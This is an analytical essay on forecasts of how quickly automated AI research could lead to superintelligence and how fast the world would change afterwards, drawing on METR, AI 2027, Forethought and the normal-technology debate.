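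In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the finding should nevertheless make people somewhat more confident in an intelligence explosion. He separates the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he previously believed, because labour seems to have risen a great deal while models gained only about two years' worth of progress on the index.

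Davidson has changed his mind less about the other steps. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of chips could cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace wouldn't reveal such a cap. He notes that some new algorithms may work well only in larger training runs, and concludes that it "could still go either way".

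METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding important despite the report's limits. The finding would be more persuasive if Anthropic hadn't redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far has therefore come mainly from AI helping people, and full automation could strengthen the feedback or expose bottlenecks that don't matter yet.

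New measurements could start to distinguish these possibilities during 2027. In the table, steady and compounding progress differ by only a point after three months, far less than the gap between METR's analyses of the same scores. After nine months they differ by 9 to 18 points, which should be easier to detect if the index still works. Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of the index's benchmarks, so someone will have to add harder ones before then.

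## How long from automated research to superintelligence: the 6 to 36 month range

Published forecasts of superintelligence range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about when AI will automate AI research. For the time from that automation to superintelligence, 6 to 36 months is a useful reference range. Most central estimates fall inside it, and the assumptions that push a forecast outside it are fairly easy to identify.

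Forecasters often use two other milestones besides the automated AI researcher and superintelligence. An automated coder can replace all of an AI company's programmers. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence has to be much better than those experts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the typical professional.

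### Davidson's framework of 2023

In 2023, Tom Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do them all, a much earlier starting point than later forecasts use. According to the AI Futures Project, his framework divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and he estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing them all. His original settings gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens the three-year gap, because the framework measures it in effective compute.

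### A century of research in about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help or more chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
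|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The superhuman coder is a stronger version of the automated coder. A company could use 5% of its chips to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The superhuman AI researcher is an automated AI researcher with the same advantages in speed and numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research, but perhaps not at anything else.

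Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. They put the overall speed-up at only 5 times because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The figure of 25 rests mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

At these speed-ups, AI would do 118 years of human work in roughly a year. Suppose the speed-up rises by a constant proportion as research advances, so that it's about 11 when research is halfway from the coder, at 5, to the researcher, at 25. The three gaps then take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, a total of about ten months. AI crosses the last gap in less than half the time it takes to cross the first, even though the last would take humans 24 times as long.

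The forecast therefore depends on the speed-up growing faster than the problems get harder. If the speed-up stayed at 25x after the automated researcher arrived, the remaining 114 years of human work would take more than four and a half years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure of their inputs. They thought humans might need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years to cross the last gap. Their 80% range for superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The range extends so late partly because they assumed that computing power for training would not grow, so nothing else would drive progress to superintelligence if the software feedback faded. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

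The *AI 2027* team's median interval from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. Their median dates for the automated AI researcher and superintelligence were nine months apart. In the *AI 2027* story, these two milestones were only four months apart, in August and December 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

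### Why the next model gave later dates

The group replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers the automation of research and what follows it. With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out a kind of diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, software kept improving twice as fast forever, even as discoveries got harder. Assuming slower growth in companies' computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the chips that experiments need added about another. The remaining year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly of how METR's time horizon would grow.

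The new model also made the takeoff interval longer. The AI Futures Project thinks a fast takeoff would depend mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Choosing better experiments still helps when a company's chips are already busy and writing code faster achieves little.

The length of this period depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if better taste is the only source of improvement. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 11 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 30 months at 1.2. Changing this ratio alone can therefore move a forecast from near the bottom of the 6 to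 36 month range to near the top.

The group is very uncertain about the ratio. In 38% of the new model's simulations, successive doublings get shorter. The model also includes growth in computing power, which makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely.

Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results by hand. He raised the chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The larger three-year change allows for AI also improving chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This still leaves a 40% chance of more than 36 months, although that is measured from the automated coder rather than from automated research.

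In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the median for the same interval at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten. He also warned against estimating an interval by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

This happens whenever both delays could be very long. Suppose the first event is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 8 years, and the second is equally likely to follow it by 1, 2 or 6 years. The median date is year 4 for the first event and, across all nine combinations, year 8 for the second. Those dates are four years apart, although the median gap between the events is two years.

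### What its authors have said since

During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier three times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because they had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

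In August they started using two other kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. For the simplest version of the coding method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months and put the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

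In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's median date for the automated coder after combining the methods was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

In August, the group also added the time it takes to train a new model with improved software, which made takeoff somewhat slower. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes two changes Brendan Halstead made to his forecast of the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He gave a 25% chance that this interval could not be shorter than six months, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in order. He also capped many of the longest simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because AI would probably speed up chip production by then.

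METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest revision. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then. Lifland and colleagues all now think an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

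By extrapolating research taste, they estimated that the automated researcher would arrive in July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold effect, the median was February 2027. They couldn't firmly conclude why the effect was so far from what the model predicted, which is a good reason not to rely much on the February date.

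The update moved the starting date a lot, but METR's evidence is much weaker support for a short interval. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research and found out nothing about the step from there to AI that dominates experts in every field. People who expect that step to take many years often think AI will need data from fields where it's slow to collect, and they could accept everything in METR's assessment without changing their view.

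The two November forecasts imply a short interval. Someone who gives a 65% chance of an automated researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year must think that, if the first arrives in 2027, there is about a three-in-four chance that the second does too.

### Three inputs and a year of simulated progress

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought estimates how many years of progress would happen in a single year once AI had fully automated AI research, if computing power stayed constant. It doesn't forecast a date for superintelligence. The results depend mainly on three inputs.

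The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as research is automated. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the human and thinks 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers who considered this case thought overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Since software accounts for roughly half of progress, software would improve about 10 times as fast. A standard growth model gave a speed-up of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, to allow for earlier AI systems having already made the easiest improvements.

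Their range for the second input, the returns to research (r), is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 after allowing for the fixed stock of chips. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches its limits. At the median settings, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

The third input, which Davidson and Houlden call their most uncertain, is the distance to those limits. They suppose that training the first automated researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ while growing up. That leaves a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Human learning also falls short of the best possible, because people see little data and spend much of their time on irrelevant things, so they add a guess for that gap. They estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between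 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ in total. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

The one-year results are close to what the initial speed-up alone would give, because over a year the simulations that accelerate roughly offset the ones that fade. If software normally supplies half of all progress and chips stay fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being above 6 and a 17% chance of being above 20.

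The feedback matters much more over four months than over one year. If the speed stayed constant, the chance of making three years of progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 40%, and making ten years of progress would be impossible. Someone who rejects Davidson and Houlden's value of r could therefore still accept their one-year result, but anyone who disagrees about the initial speed-up should change that result a lot.

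To turn this into a takeoff interval, we need to estimate how much progress is required to reach superintelligence. Forethought cites a rough estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress, a million-fold increase in effective compute, might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones that also think four times as fast. With the median initial speed-up of 8, overall progress is four times as fast as before, so six years of progress at the earlier pace would take 18 months. If superintelligence requires only three years of progress, the interval is nine months.

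Forethought estimates that its model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median scenario.

### When research might be automated

Most dates people quote are for the start of the interval, when AI research is automated. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% or higher chance of this happening by the end of 2028, but superintelligence could follow six months or ten years later.

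Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, also forecasts the start of this period, with a median date in 2032 for 99% automation. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially and that AI never automates quite all of the research. He says the model doesn't forecast the time from an automated researcher to superintelligence, because it leaves out the extra gains from superhuman research taste.

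Kwa's results show that extreme progress doesn't require complete automation. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, even though people still do a small part of the work. If that happened, the takeoff interval might never begin, since no AI system would meet the definition of an automated AI researcher.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but he told Patel in November 2026 that this might happen in 2028 or 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers could be a couple of months away. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, but he may mean automation of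 all work, in which case his date can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's date for AI research.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 for a broader event, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

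### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "forecast date" means that the period starts when the forecaster spoke or wrote, so it includes the wait for automated research.

| Forecaster | Date | First event | Last event | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do all jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Less than 1 year |
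| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Superintelligence | 9 months between median dates |
| Forethought | August 2025 | Automated AI research | One year later | About 60% for 3 or more years of progress, 20% for 10 or more |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
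| Lifland, on AXRP | August 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median about 1.25 years |
| Lifland, on AXRP | August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years |
| Kwa, for METR | February 2026 | Forecast date | 99% of AI research automated | Median 2032 |
| Clark | 2026 | Forecast date | Automated AI research | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Forecast date | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
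| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Forecast date | Automated AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Forecast date | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Forecast date | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | Forecast date | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
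| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 2026 | Forecast date | AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Forecast date | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

Some of the differences between these forecasts shrink or disappear once we account for which event each one predicts. Christiano's one in three is close to the lower end of the 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues, and the two estimates cover almost the same period. Clark's 2028 and the panel's 2050 are compatible because Clark forecasts the automation of one field, while the panel forecasts the automation of nearly all office work. Someone who accepted both would expect about two decades between the two events, far longer than 36 months.

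Lifland's median rose from about one year in 2025 to two years in 2026 partly because the starting point also changed. The earlier median is measured from the superhuman coder and the later one from the automated coder, which should arrive sooner. But his forecast did become slower, since even when measured from the superhuman coder, the December 2025 model gives only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

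The panel's disagreement with the AI Futures Project is larger after accounting for the difference between their milestones. The panel's median forecasters expect AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals about two decades after the AI Futures Project expects it to match the best experts, which is harder. The panel answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but that can't explain the whole difference, because METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about the same event over the same period, mainly because Erdil doubts that software could improve so far without more chips.

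Forecasters also attach different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Someone who agreed with the group about the technology but expected governments or companies to slow development would give later dates.

### What would make it 6 months, 36 months or longer

In a simple model, the interval is the amount of progress needed to get from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence, divided by the average speedup in progress. The amount of progress is measured in years at the pace before AI sped up research.

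| Progress needed, at the earlier pace | Progress twice as fast | 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 6 years | 36 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 12 years | 72 months | 36 months | 12 months |

If superintelligence needs six years of progress at the previous rate, reaching it in six months requires progress to be 12 times as fast. On a fixed stock of chips, software would have to improve about 24 times as fast, which is near the top of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up. A smaller initial speed-up could be enough if progress then accelerated quickly. With three-month training runs, only two new generations of models would fit into six months, so each would have to bring very large gains.

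A 36-month interval requires a much smaller speedup. If full automation added nothing to the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, six years of progress would take 36 months. To expect a longer interval, a forecaster has to think that superintelligence requires more than six years of progress or that the current pace won't last. The pace might slow if ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, or if AI has to wait for new chips or for data from slow experiments in other fields.

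Forecasts below six months usually assume that both research taste and software keep improving faster and faster, as they do in *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that the most important number for a fast explosion is how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more generally capable, and that hardly anyone had studied this publicly. Early results from P-Zero Research have since suggested that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at research-taste tasks with checkable answers. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, work by P-Zero led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast taste improves.

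## How fast the world would change after superintelligence

The dispute over how soon superintelligence would change factories, hospitals and shops is separate from the one over the takeoff interval. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists rapid transformation as its own claim, alongside the claims that AI will soon improve itself and surpass people.

### A century of progress in a decade

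*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test.

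Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI's potential research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, running a model of a given ability took a tenth of the computing power it had taken the year before, and the stock of chips for running models grew 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should grow at close to AI's rate.

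MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, which would bring more than three centuries of progress in a decade. That scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop, so their forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

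Jones's growth equation shows when the progress would arrive. Suppose researchers never duplicate each other's work, and define a year of progress as what we get from a year of research at the usual 4% growth in effort. If effort instead grows at a continuous rate m, then after t years:

years of progress = ln(1 + (0.04/m) × (e^(m × t) − 1)) / 0.04

For effort that doubles every year, m is 0.69. For fivefold growth, it is 1.61.

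| Time since the faster growth began | Years of progress if effort doubles every year | Years of progress if effort grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 36 months | 8.5 | 35 |
| 10 years | 102 | 310 |

A decade containing a century of progress could therefore begin with a fairly ordinary year, since most of the progress comes late. The table assumes that research effort starts at today's level. If the AI workforce were already many times larger than the human one when superintelligence arrived, the early gains would be much bigger.

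The formula treats research as pure thinking, although researchers also need laboratories and time for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that AI must supply ten times as much extra effort, which is little more than a guess. They also argue that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments, and that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere.

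That last point holds on average, but it's less helpful for predicting daily life, because a century of progress averaged across all fields could include very little progress in treating cancer.

### Why Amodei doesn't expect it faster

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) similarly forecasts that AI will compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He counts those 5–10 years from a point short of superintelligence, when there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

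Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One such discovery is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which comes from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

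He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5–10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because biological experiments are slow and often have to be done in order. If each treatment needs four rounds of experiments that take a year each, a superintelligence could develop a thousand treatments in parallel, but each would still take four years unless the superintelligence found a way to skip a round.

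Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks medicine could be transformed in 5–10 years even if each drug takes about a year and a few attempts are needed.

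Amodei also expects AI to keep getting smarter during this period, but he thinks this will matter less than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit the speed of progress. A reader quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to find substitutes for some slow experiments. But the substitutes have to be developed too, and researchers can only learn whether a simulation predicts a drug's effects on people by testing some drugs on people.

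### Factories that build more factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to an "industrial explosion". Today, extra machines eventually stop raising output because there aren't enough people to run them. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all human work, machines could mine materials, build power plants and assemble more robots, and each addition would help build the next.

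Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year using existing physical technology. Finally, very small machines build things at the molecular scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living things can double in days or weeks, which suggests that industry might eventually grow that fast.

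*The AI Industrial Explosion* and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimate how fast industry could copy itself, using governments' input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. As a simplified example, suppose $1 trillion of mines, factories, power plants and robots can produce $500 billion of new equipment a year after repairs. If the owners reinvest all of that output, the stock doubles in 1.7 years. If they reinvest only half and sell the rest to consumers, it doubles in 3.1 years.

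Even with a short doubling time, people might not notice the robots soon. A million capable robots, doubling in number every year, would become 8 million after three years and about a billion after ten. Early growth could be faster if car factories switched to making robots.

The first stage, with AI directing human workers, is harder to believe. Raising output tenfold in three years requires growth of 115% a year, and even over five years it requires 58%. Better instructions can help workers waste less time and material, but the available electricity would still limit output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence was unwarranted, which still seems right.

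### The speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that delegating research tasks to AI will automate research, and they also expect the rest of the economy to change slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the view of AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

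Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can invent a better method in months, but a hospital then needs a product designed for its work, evidence that it is safe and staff who know when to trust it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. An account published by O'Reilly adds a final, slowest stage, in which whole industries and sometimes laws have to adapt.

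The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. Inventors had working electric motors in the 1880s, but the productivity gains didn't come until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced it with a large electric motor gained little. The benefits came when they gave machines their own motors and rebuilt the factory around the order in which the work was done.

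It isn't clear how much of that 40-year delay would remain if the new technology could plan its own adoption. Unlike a motor, a superintelligence could redesign the factory, train the workers and draft the safety case for regulators. Suppose rebuilding and getting permission took 10 of the 40 years, and people spent the other 30 working out what to do. If AI could work that out 100 times as fast, adoption would take about 10 years. Much of the dispute depends on the real proportions, which nobody knows.

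*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI's effects will arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies in other ways. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out the delays. A hospital may still want a person to be responsible for a decision even after AI makes better decisions than its doctors.

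### The slowest step

Chan and colleagues take a rapid explosion seriously, but say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much. Scientists need time to run experiments, companies need time to create supply chains for specialised materials, and both have to comply with regulations. These delays affect some kinds of change much more than others, so looking for the slowest step in each kind of change is more useful than predicting one speed for the whole world.

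| Kind of change | Slowest step | Rough time after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations and new software | Testing the code and getting people to install it | Days to months |
| Mathematics and scientific theory | Checking the results and deciding which ones matter | Days to months |
| New drugs | Testing them in people | About a year at best, usually several |
| Power plants and chip factories | Permits, construction and specialised equipment | Years |
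| Treatments for ageing | Seeing whether people live longer | Years to decades, unless early signs in the body prove reliable |
| Courts, schools and hospitals | Changing laws, jobs and responsibility for mistakes | Years to decades |

The times are rough judgements, and a superintelligence might shorten some of them, for example by designing a power plant that workers can assemble from standard parts. The order is probably more reliable than the times, because it depends on how quickly people can test and build each thing.

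### After 6, 12 and 36 months

Neither side gives a month-by-month forecast, so the next table applies their assumptions to a world where superintelligence has just arrived and no government deliberately slows it. Narayanan and Kapoor might not accept that starting point, so the slow column shows what their account of adoption would imply if they did.

| Time after superintelligence | Fast view | Slow view |
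|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Software, cyber operations and theoretical research change dramatically. Most physical work looks the same. | AI companies and software firms change quickly. Other organisations run trials. |
| 12 months | AI directs many factory and laboratory workers. The first very effective drugs may finish testing. | Better products are on sale, but most organisations still work in the old way. |
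| 36 months | Physical output is several times higher, robots are multiplying, and some sciences have advanced by decades. | A few industries have reorganised and show clear gains. Hospitals, courts and schools have changed much less. |

If high streets still looked ordinary six months after superintelligence, that would be weak evidence for the slow view, because the fast view allows for it too. Industrial output and completed drug trials after two or three years would be much more informative. If nobody had restricted AI and output were still growing by only a few per cent a year by then, the industrial explosion would be happening much more slowly than the fast view predicts.

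### Why both sides claim the evidence of 2026

AI's abilities have improved enormously in 2026. Williams mentions thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities that AI systems found, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude. Economic statistics show no comparable change.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed. The effect on productivity also appeared small, and a recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June, so it can't reflect the strongest models of the autumn.

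Rapid progress in AI can have little effect on national productivity if it speeds up only a small share of work. If AI halves the time needed for 5% of all work, output per hour rises by about 2.6%. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which is easy to confuse with the effects of other changes in the economy. Even an important mathematical advance, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, adds almost nothing to measured output.

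People who expect slow change see the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on productivity as what they predicted. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November talk published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it's boring. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the productivity data to change only when companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. Companies that use AI to cut costs resemble the factory owners who replaced the steam engine but kept the belts.

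People who expect fast change reply that today's AI isn't the kind they mean. Patel thinks it is naive to assume GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. A company can't hand over a whole job to a system that doesn't learn the job as it goes. On this view, the delay comes from what AI still can't do, so superintelligence would remove much of the delay.

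The two explanations predict different outcomes for a company that gives AI a whole job. If missing abilities are the problem, productivity should rise soon after a model arrives that learns on the job, even in companies that haven't reorganised. If organisation is the problem, companies with the same model should get very different results, depending on how much they have reorganised. We can't tell from national averages which explanation is right while most firms hardly use AI.

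Hardware supply is already a physical bottleneck. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have climbed for data-centre products such as memory chips. Investment has grown faster than suppliers can increase production, and a superintelligence that needed more chips would start with the same factories.

### Whether the shape of the curve matters

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that AI safety discussions should focus so much on recursive self-improvement. He argues that very capable AI will transform the world whatever the shape of the curve that leads to it. If so, disproving the intelligence explosion would not show that AI is safe or that society can carry on as before.

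MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario supports him, since it produces centuries of progress in a decade without a software feedback loop. Williams similarly argues that sceptics' best arguments are reasons to expect slower or less extreme change than enthusiasts do, but not reasons to doubt its direction.

Speed matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. If technology improved ten times as fast, people would still think and negotiate at their current speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different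 and filled with far more risks".

Chan and colleagues add that AI can speed up some threats more than the defences against them. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at AI's speed, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes. Society would have more time if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it did in all of them.

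Smith is therefore right that governments should prepare for very capable AI even if they don't expect an explosion, but the speed affects which preparations can work. With ten years' warning of a new biological threat, a government could build vaccine factories and fix their faults. With one year's warning, it would have to rely mostly on what it had already built. Slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy wouldn't give it much more time, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and schools.

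## How to state and score forecasts over months

A government choosing between preparations that take one year and preparations that take ten needs forecasts that can be shown to be wrong. "Superintelligence within 6 to 36 months of automated research" is not yet such a forecast. If superintelligence had not arrived by 2031, the forecast's defenders could still say that AI had never fully automated the research, or that a new law had slowed progress.

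### What a testable forecast needs

To rule out such excuses, a forecaster has to name the first and last events, say how people would recognise each, state any conditions, give a distribution with a separate chance that progress never accelerates, and list early signs.

The choice of events matters because small differences in wording can change the answer greatly. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The starting event also has to be fixed, because someone who says every January that superintelligence is "6 to 36 months away" can keep moving the deadline for decades.

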